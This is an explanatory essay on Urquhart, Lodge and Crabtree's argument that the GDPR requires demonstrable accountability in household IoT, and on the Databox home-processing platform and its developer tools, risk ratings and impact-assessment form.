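# Demonstrable accountability in the Internet of Things: the proposal of Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree

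## What the law requires companies to demonstrate, and why household devices make it hard

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday devices that sense or act and connect to the internet, such as thermostats, door locks, bathroom scales and voice-controlled speakers. Most send their readings to remote data centres, known as the cloud, where companies store them and look for patterns. Readings from a home reveal a good deal about the people in it, so many of these readings are personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, governs what companies may do with personal data. It also requires them to be able to show that they comply, a duty lawyers call accountability.

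In *Demonstrably doing accountability in the Internet of Things*, Lachlan Urquhart, Tom Lodge and Andy Crabtree ask what it would take to meet the legal duty to demonstrate accountability in the home. Urquhart works on information technology law, and Lodge and Crabtree are computer scientists. All three were at the University of Nottingham's School of Computer Science when they wrote the article. They posted a preprint in January 2018, four months before the GDPR took effect. The *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* published the article online on 24 December 2018 and in the first issue of its 2019 volume. Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree propose Databox, a small computer that processes a household's data inside the home, and they base their case for it on a reading of the law.

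The GDPR assigns duties by role. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data, and is responsible for that processing. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, as a hosting company might. The data subject is the person the data is about, and a supervisory authority is the independent public body that enforces the regulation in a member state. In a simple case, the company that sells a connected scale and runs its app is the controller, and whoever steps on the scale is the data subject. Lawyers disagree about who the controller is once the processing moves into the home.

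### Four problems in the connected home

The first difficulty is consent, one of six legal grounds on which a company may process personal data. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must express it by a statement or a clear action, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. If a company relies on consent to process health data, that consent must be explicit. Websites ask for consent with a long policy and a button. Urquhart and colleagues cite research showing that people do not read these policies. Those who do cannot renegotiate the terms and might not understand them. Many household devices have no screen on which to show a policy. They communicate through lights, sounds, vibration or a text message to somebody's phone. They are also used in homes with children, for whom the GDPR requires especially clear language.

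Article 7(1) makes this harder, because a controller that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. A scale that records whoever steps on it produces no evidence that a weekend guest consented. But Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree suggest that new ways of interacting with devices might let people renegotiate consent as they go along, instead of settling it once at the start.

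A household also may not know what a device records, who receives the data or how long anyone keeps it, which undermines the rights that the GDPR gives data subjects. They can see the data that a controller holds (Article 15), correct it (16), object to its processing (21), restrict that processing (18), take the data to another company in a machine-readable format (20) or demand its erasure (17). Urquhart and colleagues arrange these rights in that order as a "spectrum" along which a person can escalate, though they concede that the regulation does not rank them.

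Under the GDPR, the general right to object covers processing based on a public task or someone's legitimate interests, while the right to portability covers processing based on consent or a contract (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). Outside direct marketing, one person can therefore seldom use both against the same processing, which makes the rights hard to arrange as successive steps. This does not affect Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree's main point, that nobody can exercise any of these rights over a record they do not suspect exists.

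Devices that exchange data with each other create a further difficulty. Home management systems such as Apple's HomeKit already link products from different manufacturers, often with no person watching. In the article's example, bathroom scales sense a user's rapid weight loss, a possible sign of illness. Suppose the user also wears a fitness tracker because a health insurer requires it. If the scales pass their readings to the tracker, the insurer may learn of the weight loss even though the user never chose to disclose it. Urquhart and colleagues hold that this transfer should happen only if the user wants it. In a similar example, a smart mirror detects a skin condition and an automatic reordering button, perhaps sponsored by a pharmaceutical company, obtains the information.

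Both cases are hypothetical, and the article reports no insurer that has done this. Weight loss that indicates illness is data concerning health, which Article 9 forbids companies to process unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A company relying on consent would have to produce a record of it, but an automatic exchange between two devices typically leaves no such record.

Many services keep sensor data in the cloud, on servers outside the EU, where companies pool them to train machine-learning algorithms or develop new products. Users struggle to find out where their data are, and it may be unclear which country's law applies. Article 3(2) of the GDPR does cover controllers outside the Union that offer goods or services to people in it or monitor their behaviour there, but Urquhart and colleagues still prefer to keep data near the user. Local storage would settle where the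 data are, but some devices, such as the scales, have no screen, so the proposal also needs an interface.

### From one sentence to the whole regulation

The legal argument begins with Article 5. Its first paragraph sets out six principles:

- lawfulness, fairness and transparency;
- purpose limitation, which ties data to the purposes for which a company collected them;
- data minimisation, which limits the data to what those purposes need;
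- accuracy;
- storage limitation, which limits how long data may identify people;
- integrity and confidentiality, meaning security.

Article 5(2) then makes the controller responsible for compliance with these principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate" that compliance. Urquhart and colleagues distinguish a substantive duty to obey the principles from a procedural duty to show the relevant people that the controller has done so. The 1980 privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already held controllers accountable, and Urquhart and colleagues consider the explicit demand for demonstration to be what is new in the GDPR. A company could therefore handle its customers' data impeccably and still break the law because it could not demonstrate that it had.

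Article 24(1) then requires the controller to take appropriate technical and organisational measures "to ensure and to be able to demonstrate" that its processing accords with "this Regulation". Reading the two articles together, Urquhart and colleagues conclude that accountability means complying with the entire GDPR and demonstrating that compliance. They write that the principle is therefore much broader than it first appears.

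The text mostly supports this wide reading, though the breadth comes from Article 24 and not from Article 5(2), which refers only to the six principles. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, also favour it. In the Official Journal of the European Union, recitals 74, 78 and 82 all refer to demonstrating compliance with "this Regulation". Recital 85 is stronger evidence because it uses the phrase "the accountability principle" in connection with reporting data breaches, a duty that appears in Article 33 and not among the six principles. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.

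Article 24 adjusts the duty to demonstrate compliance according to the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing and the risks for individuals, but Article 5(2) does not. Article 83 also sets the GDPR's upper tier of fines, up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, for breaches of Article 5, while it does not list Article 24 among the provisions that attract a fine. A regulator can therefore penalise a company directly for failing to show that it minimised data. If the company cannot show that it met a duty outside the six principles, the regulator will usually need to rely on the article that contains that duty. "Demonstrate compliance with everything" is a fair summary of what a careful company should prepare for, but it is less precise about what Article 5(2) alone can enforce.

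Article 24 also requires companies to take risk into account. Where processing is likely to result in a high risk, Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and safeguards, before the processing starts. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, gave nine examples of high-risk processing, including combining datasets, using new technology and handling data about vulnerable people. Urquhart and colleagues infer that many household devices will need an assessment, and they wonder why the law does not require one every time. Recital 89 suggests why: the previous law made companies notify authorities of their processing regardless of risk, which cost money and did not always improve protection, so the legislators chose to concentrate on the risky cases.

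Article 25 requires data protection by design and default. The controller must build safeguards into a system both when it chooses the means of processing and while the processing runs, and the default settings must limit processing to the data needed for each purpose. Recital 78 mentions measures such as minimising data, replacing names with codes early and letting people monitor the processing. Urquhart and colleagues take this to mean that the GDPR calls on system designers to help solve the problem, though they admit that the role of design in the law "remains unsettled".

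That admission is justified. Article 25 binds controllers, while Recital 78 says only that the makers of products and applications "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. This leaves a gap when one firm builds the device and another decides what to do with the data. Article 25 also allows for the state of the art and the cost of implementation, and it prescribes no architecture. Under Articles 24(3) and 25(3), a company may use an approved certification to help prove compliance. A computer in the home is one lawful way to demonstrate compliance, and a well-kept file of policies, records and certificates may be another.

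### What an account is, and who receives it

The GDPR deliberately does not specify what form the demonstration must take. In 2010 the Article 29 Working Party argued that a general principle would be more flexible than a fixed list of measures, because authorities could judge case by case which measures were appropriate. Urquhart and colleagues turn for more guidance to Charles Raab, a scholar of privacy policy, who compares giving an account to telling a story and distinguishes three levels of accountability. At the lowest level, an organisation reports what it did. At the second, people can question the report, and data subjects can offer their own version. At the highest, somebody can impose sanctions when the account is poor or missing.

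For the bathroom scales, a notice that the manufacturer shares weight readings with partners reaches the first level. The second level requires a way for the owner to find out which partners received which readings, and to dispute the answer. The third requires an authority or a court. Household devices tend to fall short at the second level, because a person can hardly question an exchange that left no visible trace.

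Raab's scheme ranks accounts but, as Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree acknowledge, doesn't specify what a good one contains. Industry projects in Galway, Paris and Madrid had tried to specify this, and proposed mostly organisational measures: internal policies, staff training, regular risk analysis and a complaints procedure. Urquhart and colleagues accept that these matter and add technical measures such as encryption. But they emphasise practice, because a measure on paper demonstrates nothing until people use it in their daily work. This is why the paper's title refers to "doing" accountability.

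Article 5(2) also does not specify to whom the controller must demonstrate compliance. The Madrid Resolution, an attempt at international privacy standards, named supervisory authorities and data subjects. Other parts of the GDPR set different duties to these two audiences. Article 30 requires the controller to keep written records of its processing and give them to the authority on request. Articles 12 to 15 require it to give data subjects concise information in plain language. A complete technical log might satisfy the authority but be incomprehensible to someone using smart scales.

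Urquhart and colleagues include app developers, alongside data subjects, among the main recipients of the account. This goes beyond the GDPR, which does not entitle developers to receive one. Developers who work for the controller normally help to produce the account. Including them as recipients makes sense as a design aim, because someone who does not notice a risk while writing an app is unlikely to explain it to anyone later.

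### Seven requirements

Developers cannot easily work from the GDPR's 99 articles and 173 recitals, so Urquhart and colleagues condense the obligations into seven requirements. They describe these as a starting point, not an exhaustive list.

| Requirement | Main GDPR provisions |
|---|---|
| 1. Limit initial data collection | Purpose limitation, 5(1)(b); data minimisation, 5(1)(c); storage limitation, 5(1)(e) |
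| 2. Restrict international transfers | General rule, 44; countries with adequate protection, 45; safeguards, 46; binding corporate rules, 47 |
| 3. Respond to control rights | Access, 15; rectification, 16; erasure, 17; restriction, 18; notice to recipients, 19; portability, 20; objection, 21 |
| 4. Guarantee transparency | Clear communication, 12; information for data subjects, 13–14; automated decisions, 22; records, 30 |
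| 5. Ensure lawful processing | Lawfulness, 5(1)(a); legal grounds, 6; consent, 4(11) and 7–9 |
| 6. Protect storage and security | Accuracy, 5(1)(d); integrity and confidentiality, 5(1)(f); security, 32; breach notification, 33–34 |
| 7. Articulate and meet responsibilities | Design and default, 25; impact assessment, 35; data protection officer, 37 and 39; codes of conduct, 40–41; certification, 42–43 |

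The groups are practical, and some provisions do not fit them neatly. Article 22 appears under transparency, although it mainly limits what companies may do. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. The right has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. Recital 71 adds an explanation of the decision, which Article 22 itself omits. Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree note that all this depends on somebody being able to account for the algorithm's reasoning, which is doubtful with machine learning.

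### What has changed since the article appeared

The article's account of Requirement 2 has become outdated fastest. It describes Privacy Shield, a 2016 arrangement under which American companies could receive European data if they promised to follow certain principles. The EU Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020 in *Schrems II*, largely because US surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The European Commission approved a successor, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025. A company that designed its transfers around the 2018 rules would have lost its legal basis for them within two years, which supports the article's case for keeping data in the home.

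For household devices, the most important new law is the Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, which has applied since 12 September 2025. It entitles users of a connected product to the data it generates, free of charge and, where feasible, continuously and in real time. Users can also tell the company to pass the data to a third party. Manufacturers must design products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 to give users direct access to the data, where relevant and technically feasible. The GDPR only encouraged manufacturers to consider data protection when designing products. The Data Act does not cover what a company infers from the data, and its rights belong to the person who owns or rents the device, who may not be the person the data describes.

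Court rulings have meanwhile given the word "demonstrate" more force. In a dispute over a tax authority's demand for a company's data, the Court required the authority, as controller, to prove that it was asking for no more data, and for no longer a period, than it strictly needed, as the law firm Eubelius explains in *Information requested by the tax authorities*. ICLR's case report *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) concerns a cyberattack on another controller, Bulgaria's revenue agency, that put many people's data on the internet. The Court held that in a claim for damages the controller must prove that its security was appropriate, although a successful attack does not by itself prove that it was inappropriate. This helps the owner of a hacked device, since the manufacturer holds nearly all the evidence, but the owner must still prove the damage.

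A ruling of 2 December 2025 made the duty apply earlier. According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the operator of an online marketplace is responsible for personal data in its users' advertisements. Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. The summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), lists the accountability principle among the provisions at issue. The judgment is about marketplaces, but the court's reasoning should interest anyone who runs a platform on which other people process personal data.

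Proposals from the European Commission would lighten some of the duties in the table. At present Article 30 exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records, unless their processing is risky, more than occasional or involves sensitive data. A small firm that sells connected scales must still keep records, because it regularly processes sensitive data about health. In May 2025 the Commission proposed to raise the threshold to 750 employees and to require organisations below it to keep records only where their processing is likely to be high risk. Its "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would require companies to report a breach to the authority only when a high risk is likely, and within 96 hours instead of 72. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying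 the person. Each proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council to become law.

The United Kingdom, the authors' own country, has maintained its own version of the GDPR since the end of 2020. The official legislation website publishes it, with British amendments, as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British rules on automated decisions, keeping the stricter ones mainly for sensitive data. A company that sells the same scales in Nottingham and Dublin must now demonstrate compliance with two sets of rules.

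## How Databox processes data in the home and shows the user what happens

With Databox, a company supplies an app that processes the household's data on a box in the home, and the company receives only the results. Everything the app reads or sends passes through the box, so the household gets a record of it.

### Origins

In *Personal Data* (2015), Hamed Haddadi and colleagues proposed the Databox, a service that gathers a person's data and can make them available to others. At least one part of it would be physical, such as a home hub. In *Personal data management with the Databox* (2016), Mortier, Zhao and colleagues described a software architecture and a prototype with which a person could manage, log and audit other people's access to the data. In *Building accountability into the Internet of Things* (2018), Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues extended the design to household devices and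 tied it to the GDPR. Urquhart was also among that paper's sixteen authors.

The idea of sending the question to the data predates Databox. Crabtree and colleagues trace it to Dataware, a 2011 design in which a person approved or rejected each request and the system returned only the answer. *Personal information self-management* (2021), a survey of such technologies, groups Databox with openPDS, Mydex and Fargo. Like Databox, openPDS returns answers and withholds the raw data, whereas HAT (the Hub of All Things) gives apps raw data in exchange for services. Crabtree and colleagues argue that Databox offers more tools for complying with the GDPR, and that it lets a household manage shared devices together. Joint management matters for devices such as thermostats, whose readings seldom concern only one person.

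### One app, from installation to withdrawal

A data source is a device or an online account. For each source, software called a driver writes the readings into a data store, a small database that holds only that source's data. Stores and apps run in containers, which keep programs on the same computer apart from each other. Urquhart and colleagues describe an app that uses temperature, humidity and air-quality readings to create a new store describing conditions in the home. Their example ends there, but suppose the app also sends a weekly damp rating to a ventilation company.

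The user finds the app in an app store and must complete its manifest before the box will install it. The manifest is a notice in three layers:

- The short layer explains in plain language what the app is for, whether data will leave the box and whether the user can later see those data online. It also shows other users' ratings and a rating of the app's risks.
- The condensed layer gives the information that Article 13 of the GDPR requires, including who will receive the data and what safeguards cover a transfer abroad.
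- The full layer holds the legal terms and conditions.

The user also sets limits in the manifest, choosing which sensors the app may read and, as far as the devices allow, how often it may sample them. A well-designed app also lets the user choose how often it reports to the company, from continuously to once a month. Refusing a sensor may mean losing a feature. In *Accountable Internet of Things?*, an earlier outline of the model by Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues, the manifest updates the available services as the user changes the settings. It also warns what certain data can reveal. For instance, carbon dioxide readings, which the damp app's air-quality sensor might collect, indicate whether anybody is at home.

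Once the user accepts, the box turns the completed manifest into machine-readable rules, and a component called the arbiter enforces them by issuing access tokens. *Zest* (Moore, Arcia-Moret and colleagues, 2019) describes the communication protocol behind this. A driver can write only to its own store. To read a store, an app must present a token, which the store checks. Each token can specify at least the permitted operation (reading, writing or deleting), the location of the data and the component that will receive the token. The damp app might therefore hold a token to read humidity but none to delete those readings or to open the door lock's store. The project's published code also requires tokens. According to Databox's *store json*, the documentation for one type of store, every request must carry a token from the arbiter.

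The app now reads the three stores, calculates the result on the box and writes it to the new store. Other apps can read that store with the user's permission, but apps cannot contact each other directly. Moore and colleagues describe one app that captures an image and leaves it in a store, where a second app collects it, recognises faces and leaves the result. Tokens control both steps. If the scales and the fitness tracker were connected only through Databox, weight readings could not pass between them without a permission and a log entry, but two devices with a direct link could still exchange the readings unseen.

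The app cannot send out the finished damp rating by itself. A network component blocks direct connections, and a separate export component sends data only if the manifest permits it. The company has to provide an encrypted connection. Before the rating is sent, the user can preview it on the dashboard, the screen for managing the box. The stores record queries and exports in an audit log, which the user can also read there. One preview a week is manageable, but few households would keep looking if an app reported hourly and produced 168 previews a week.

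The user can stop or uninstall the app at any time, which withdraws consent and ends the processing. Doing so does not retrieve ratings the company already has. Crabtree and colleagues also cannot guarantee that a device will keep working after its owner withdraws consent, because that depends on the manufacturer.

### What the box enforces, discloses and cannot reach

Urquhart and colleagues match these parts to their seven requirements in a table. The table is their own mapping and not a compliance test, and all three of them had helped to write the paper that set out the model. It lists measures of very different strength side by side. A token can make an unauthorised reading impossible, while a notice only tells the user what a company intends. The measures look less uniform when sorted by what the box can compel:

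| Requirement | Enforced on the box | Only disclosed | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit initial data collection | An app reads only the stores that the user opens to it | The purpose of the processing | Readings that a device sends straight to its maker |
| 2. Restrict international transfers | No export without permission in the manifest | Recipients, their location and legal safeguards | Where a recipient sends the results next |
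| 3. Respond to control rights | Users can delete stores and stop apps | Whether a company gives online access to exported data | Results that a company already holds |
| 4. Guarantee transparency | Stores log queries and exports | How an app arrives at its result | Further analysis on the company's servers |
| 5. Ensure lawful processing | No installation without a completed manifest | The information that informed consent requires | Whether the user understood it, and whether others in the home agree |
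| 6. Protect storage and security | Separate encrypted stores, opened by tokens | Log entries that may point to a breach | Security at the device maker or the recipient |
| 7. Articulate and meet responsibilities | The app store refuses apps without a manifest | An app's risk rating and verified status | The company's own impact assessment, staff and policies |

Databox mostly discloses the purpose of processing without enforcing it. The manifest may state that an app uses humidity readings to detect damp, and the arbiter can keep that app away from other stores. But the three restrictions that every Zest system must support do not include purpose, so the app could use the same readings to work out when people shower. They do not include frequency either, so the box would need a further restriction or a setting in the driver to enforce the sampling rate that the user chose.

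The claim that only results leave the box needs a similar qualification. In discussion of the 2018 paper, somebody asked how Databox checks that an app does what its manifest states. Crabtree and colleagues answered that the arbiter limits what an app can read, the export component controls whether it can send anything, and the log records both. Users can also preview results and inspect the app's operations, and developers might one day build apps that monitor other apps. None of the existing checks automatically examines the content of an export. An app with permission to read humidity and to export could therefore send the readings themselves as its "result", and only an attentive user would notice. The architecture makes data minimisation much easier, but minimisation still depends on how developers write their apps.

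Devices that send their data to the cloud first are a larger gap, because many household products work this way. Databox can fetch a copy for other apps to use at home if the manufacturer offers an interface, but the original stays with the manufacturer, under the manufacturer's terms. Crabtree and colleagues accept that the full benefit depends on manufacturers letting their products connect to a local box, and that they cannot force a company to give users online access to exported data. They can only give apps that don't provide this access a worse risk rating and, where possible, recommend alternatives.

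### Security and performance

Urquhart and colleagues compare a central server to a honey pot, where one successful attack yields everybody's data. They compare Databox to a honeycomb, because an attacker would have to break into each container separately and would find encrypted data inside. They conclude that attacking data on the box is "extremely challenging", but they report no test of this.

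A token for one store does not open another, but this separation has a weak point. *Personal information self-management* describes the architecture as centralised around the arbiter, and in the Zest design a manager component controls which tokens the arbiter may issue and to whom. An attacker who controlled either component could presumably obtain tokens for every store in the home. The isolation method also changed as the project developed. The outline by Crabtree and colleagues placed each source's data in its own small virtual machine, whereas Moore and colleagues use Docker containers. Containers share the core of one operating system, so a flaw there could expose all of them.

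The logs might help to detect a breach, but Urquhart and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out how best to do this. Software may recognise some breaches, while others may need an expert. The GDPR requires the controller to report a breach, but the log is in the customer's home. The article does not explain how a company would learn of a suspicious entry in time to meet the 72-hour deadline.

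In 2018, Crabtree and colleagues announced plans to compare Databox's performance on the Intel NUC, a fairly powerful mini-computer, and the cheap Raspberry Pi 3. They would measure overall speed, memory use as the number of apps and sources grew, the read and write speed of the stores, network delays, and the overhead of logging and checking tokens. Their paper contains no results, and Moore and colleagues published a protocol design without timings. The store described in Databox's documentation, which its developers called temporary, did not run on ARM processors, the type found in a Raspberry Pi. Crabtree and colleagues called the model "largely symbolic" in January 2018, although anyone could download working code.

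### The claim that local storage "negates" rights

Urquhart and colleagues write in the article's table that, for both international transfers and control rights, "the requirement is negated" insofar as no app takes data off the box. If no company holds the data, there is nobody to ask for access or erasure. The user opens the dashboard instead of writing to a company that has a month to reply. In the body of the article, they write more cautiously that the box negates these rights "to some extent".

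Databox supports the rights of access and portability best, because the user already holds the data. For rectification, the published descriptions of the dashboard mention redacting, clearing and deleting a store, but not correcting a wrong reading.

Moore and colleagues build the stores on a system that keeps a history of every change, so that the box can show what happened to the data. This history may preserve a reading after the user deletes it, unless deletion also removes the earlier versions. They do not explain whether it does.

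The rights also belong to the person the data describe, who may not be the person running the box. Crabtree and colleagues provide for several user accounts, and a household can require everyone who shares a store to agree before anyone deletes it. That prevents one person from destroying another's data, but it also lets a housemate stop someone from erasing their own. A guest without an account has no controls. The team had planned to tailor what each person sees, including family and friends. The University of Nottingham's *Privacy-by-Design*, an account of the five-year fellowship behind much of this research, reports that they had specified this feature but not yet implemented it.

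Once the damp rating reaches the ventilation company, the customer has the usual rights against that company. The Databox log shows what the company received, so the customer knows which data to ask about, a benefit that the word "negates" obscures.

### Consent as the only legal ground

Databox apps may rely on only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds, consent. Urquhart and colleagues do not argue at length for this restriction, but it suits the design. When a user consents to an app reading a named set of sensors at a chosen rate, the box can translate that consent into rules, and the user can switch the processing off by withdrawing it. A company's claim that it has a "legitimate interest" in someone's humidity readings would be much harder to express as a token.

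Because Databox relies on consent, users can withdraw that consent rather than use the right to object, which does not cover consent-based processing outside direct marketing. Local storage has little to do with this, although the article counts objection among the rights that local storage negates.

The restriction has drawbacks. An alarm company would normally process sensor data because its contract with the customer requires it, but on Databox it would have to ask for consent, which the customer could withdraw overnight while the contract continued. A three-layer notice also does not ensure that anyone reads past the first layer, and the person who completes the manifest may be unable to consent for everyone whose presence the sensors register.

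A completed manifest provides evidence that a particular user agreed to particular processing, which the scales in the earlier example lacked. Under Article 7(1), however, the company must produce this evidence, and the household can see the box's records more easily than the company can. Urquhart and colleagues expect these records to help regulators with their inquiries, but they do not describe how a company would obtain a copy of the manifest or the log from a customer's home.

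### Inferences

The right to data portability covers data that a person has provided to a company, but not what the company infers from it. A customer could ask for humidity readings in a machine-readable format, but not for the company's conclusion that the house is damp or empty on weekdays. Urquhart and colleagues see this as a problem because the conclusion may do more harm than the readings. They propose encouraging developers to make the inference on the box.

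In their example, the description of conditions in the home is an inference, and it sits in a store that the user controls. The user can delete it or give a different app access to it. Urquhart, Sailaja and McAuley (2018), in *Realising the Right to Data Portability for the Domestic Internet of Things*, point out that competing companies can offer apps on the same box, which makes it easy to move data between services. A household could therefore switch ventilation companies and keep its record of damp, which Article 20 would not guarantee.

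This works only for inferences that an app makes and stores at home. Databox encourages local processing through risk ratings and a badge for apps that export no data, but it does not require it. A company that receives a weekly damp rating can draw further conclusions on its own servers, and the right to portability will not cover those conclusions either. Crabtree and colleagues recognise the related danger that a developer with several apps in the same home could combine their results into a detailed profile. They suggest an app that would watch for such combinations and warn the user what somebody could infer from them.

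## How the development tools make programmers consider data protection

Databox can stop an app from reading a sensor that the user has not given it access to, but the app's developer still decides whether to export a weekly damp rating or the humidity readings it is based on. The Nottingham team therefore built a visual development environment for Databox apps that shows developers the data protection consequences of a design choice as they make it. The team calls it either an SDK (software development kit) or an IDE (integrated development environment) in its papers.

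### Why the team addresses developers

In *Privacy Engineering for Domestic IoT*, Lodge and Crabtree (2019) give mostly practical reasons for addressing data protection in the development tools. They cite research showing that developers generally lack the competence to manage privacy. A lone developer or a small firm is unlikely to have a privacy expert to ask, and an expert may not understand what a change in the code does to the data. Checklists and frameworks are separate from the software developers use to write programs, so developers may consult them late, when changes are harder to make.

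Many people who build household apps are not professionals. In *IoT App Development*, Lodge, Crabtree and Brown (2018) point to services such as If This Then That (IFTTT), which let people link devices and websites through simple rules without programming. They cite a study by Milijana Surbatovich and colleagues, which found that half of nearly 20,000 such rules violated secrecy or integrity, meaning that private data could leak or untrusted data could trigger an action.

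The GDPR gives developers a weaker legal reason to consider data protection than the team suggests. Lodge and Crabtree write that it obliges developers to take data protection by design into account "whether application developers like it or not". But Article 25 places that duty on controllers, and Lodge and colleagues accept that most app developers are not controllers. Still, a controller that must assess an app's risks needs to know how the app works, and the developer is usually the person who can explain it.

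### Building an app from linked nodes

The development environment runs in a web browser and adapts Node-RED, an open-source tool from IBM. The developer places blocks called nodes on a canvas and draws lines between them to show where the data go. Source nodes supply readings from a device or an online account, processor nodes change or combine them, and output nodes display a result, operate a device or export data from the box. The damp app would need three sources (temperature, humidity and air quality), a processor to calculate the rating and an output to export it.

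By 2019 there were several types of processor. A profiler infers something new about a person, and the GDPR restricts automated profiling. A privacy pattern applies a ready-made safeguard such as anonymisation or encryption. A function node runs whatever JavaScript the developer writes. The environment can calculate what a ready-made node does to the data, but it cannot do this reliably for arbitrary code.

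In *Enabling Trusted App Development @ The Edge*, Lodge, Brown and Crabtree (2018) describe how the tool also makes programming easier. Each node has a defined format for the data it accepts and produces, so the environment can flag an incompatible connection before the app runs. Developers can test an app on simulated readings without owning a Databox. When they publish it, the environment fills in the sensors, sampling rates and outputs in the manifest. The developer adds the app's purpose, its benefits and the remaining legal information.

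At this stage the developer also marks each data source as compulsory or optional, and the user later chooses which optional ones to allow. The detailed consent that Databox offers therefore depends partly on the developer. If the developer marks every source as compulsory, the user can only accept them all or do without the app.

Apps built with the tool record how data move through the nodes, and the user can inspect this record. In an example from Crabtree and colleagues, a home insurance app turns electricity readings into the probability that the house is occupied at different times of day. It combines these probabilities with location, alarm and door-sensor data and sends the insurer a score. The user can see the values entering and leaving each node. This partly provides the explanation of automated decisions that Article 13 requires, but it does not show why the insurer's formula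 weights occupancy as it does.

### Risk ratings and badges

Each node has a predefined range of risk on a scale from 0 to 5. Its score within that range depends on how the developer configures it, for example which hardware it uses and how often it collects data. The app's rating combines the scores of all its nodes. Urquhart and colleagues include legal risks, such as sending data outside the EU; technological risks, such as using unverified code; and social risks, such as revealing sensitive information.

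According to Lodge, Crabtree and Brown in *Developing GDPR Compliant Apps For The Edge*, the features that most influence the rating are exporting data, operating physical equipment, using insecure hardware and running unverified code. The rating therefore covers some dangers outside the GDPR, such as switching on an empty kettle. It changes as the developer works. If the developer of the damp app replaced the export with a display inside the home, the rating should fall.

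The app store shows the rating as a shield beside the stars that users award. Low-risk apps that the platform has approved display a "verified" status, and apps that send no data off the box receive a tick. Developers may also build apps without the tool, and the store then rates them from their features and the information supplied. Apps receive a high-risk rating if they export data without giving users online access to it or if they are posted as unverified.

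The numerical scale makes the rating look more exact than it is. Lodge and colleagues give no formula for combining the nodes' scores, and they call the rating a "placeholder". It also doesn't account for where people will use the app. In their example, showing someone's browsing history on a screen at home carries different risks from showing it to an employer. They plan to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm separately. For now, the rating is more useful for comparing two versions of one app than for comparing a door lock with a diet tracker.

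### Labels for personal data

A rating for the whole app does not show the developer which data cause the risk. The environment therefore also labels the lines between nodes according to the personal data that flow along them. There are six labels:

| Label | Data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| i1 | Identify a person directly | Full name |
| i2 | Identify a person indirectly | Age, postcode and birthplace together |
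| p1 | Evidently personal | Salary |
| p2 | Personal, derived from other data | Income, from browsing data |
| s1 | Sensitive | Health record |
| s2 | Sensitive, derived from other data | Race, from postcode |

For derived data, a rule sets the conditions that make an inference possible. It may require certain other data, a minimum sampling rate or both. The scheme also separates what an app could infer from what it does infer. For instance, browsing data and gender may be enough to infer that someone is pregnant. Pregnancy is "inferable" if an app holds both, and "inferred" if one of the app's nodes makes the inference. This alerts the developer to inferences that a recipient of the data could make even if the app does not.

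Lodge and Crabtree give Bluetooth scans as an example. A scan records the addresses of nearby devices, and repeated scans can show whose phones are often near each other. Under the tool's rule, social relationships are inferable if an app collects these addresses at least once every 300 seconds. A developer whose app scans every minute can therefore remove this label by scanning every ten minutes instead, although the addresses still identify people indirectly.

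Their second example uses an accelerometer, which measures movement along the x, y and z axes. According to the rule, someone could infer the user's gender from readings on all three axes at the threshold rate of 15 Hz (15 readings a second). A node combines the readings with the user's full name, so the line leaving it carries the labels i1 (for the name) and p2 (for gender). If the developer sets the node to pass on only x and y, p2 disappears, leaving only i1. The environment then recalculates the labels on every later line.

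A missing label means only that the data match none of the tool's rules, which people wrote by hand. Lodge and Crabtree do not report testing whether two axes are enough to reveal gender. Scans 301 seconds apart can reveal social relationships about as well as scans 300 seconds apart. Lodge and Crabtree acknowledge that their rules cannot cover every type of personal data or every possible inference. Under the GDPR, movement readings attached to a full name are personal data whether or not they reveal gender.

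Shared devices are another weak point. In 2018, Lodge and colleagues assumed that all the data sources in an app belonged to one user. This assumption fails for bathroom scales that a family shares.

### Does a health insurance app need an impact assessment?

The Article 29 Working Party gives nine examples of high-risk processing, which serve as criteria for deciding when the GDPR requires an impact assessment. Processing that meets two of the criteria normally needs an assessment. The development environment presents the criteria as a form.

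Lodge and Crabtree demonstrate it with a health insurance app. A profiler node builds a health profile from a smartwatch's heart trace and the user's postcode, while a function node calculates a score from grocery purchases. The app combines the two results and exports them to generate a quote. When the developer connects the export node, an exclamation mark appears. Selecting it opens the form, which asks for a yes or no on each criterion and shows relevant information from the app:

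| Criterion | What the app's design shows | What the developer may still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation or scoring | The profiler fixes the answer at "yes" | Nothing |
| 2. Automated decisions with legal or similar effects | The app contains a profiler | Whether a person reviews the quote |
| 3. Preventing someone from using a right, service or contract | Nothing | Whether the insurer may refuse cover |
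| 4. Systematic monitoring | The heart trace makes monitoring possible | Whether anyone will monitor the user |
| 5. Sensitive or highly personal data | The app uses identity, shopping and heart data | Little, because a heart trace is health data |
| 6. Matching or combining datasets | Personal data leave the box | Whether the insurer will add other records |
| 7. Innovative use or technology | Nothing | Whether the use is new |
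| 8. Large-scale processing | Personal data leave the box | How many people will use the app |
| 9. Vulnerable people | Nothing | Whether users include children, for example |

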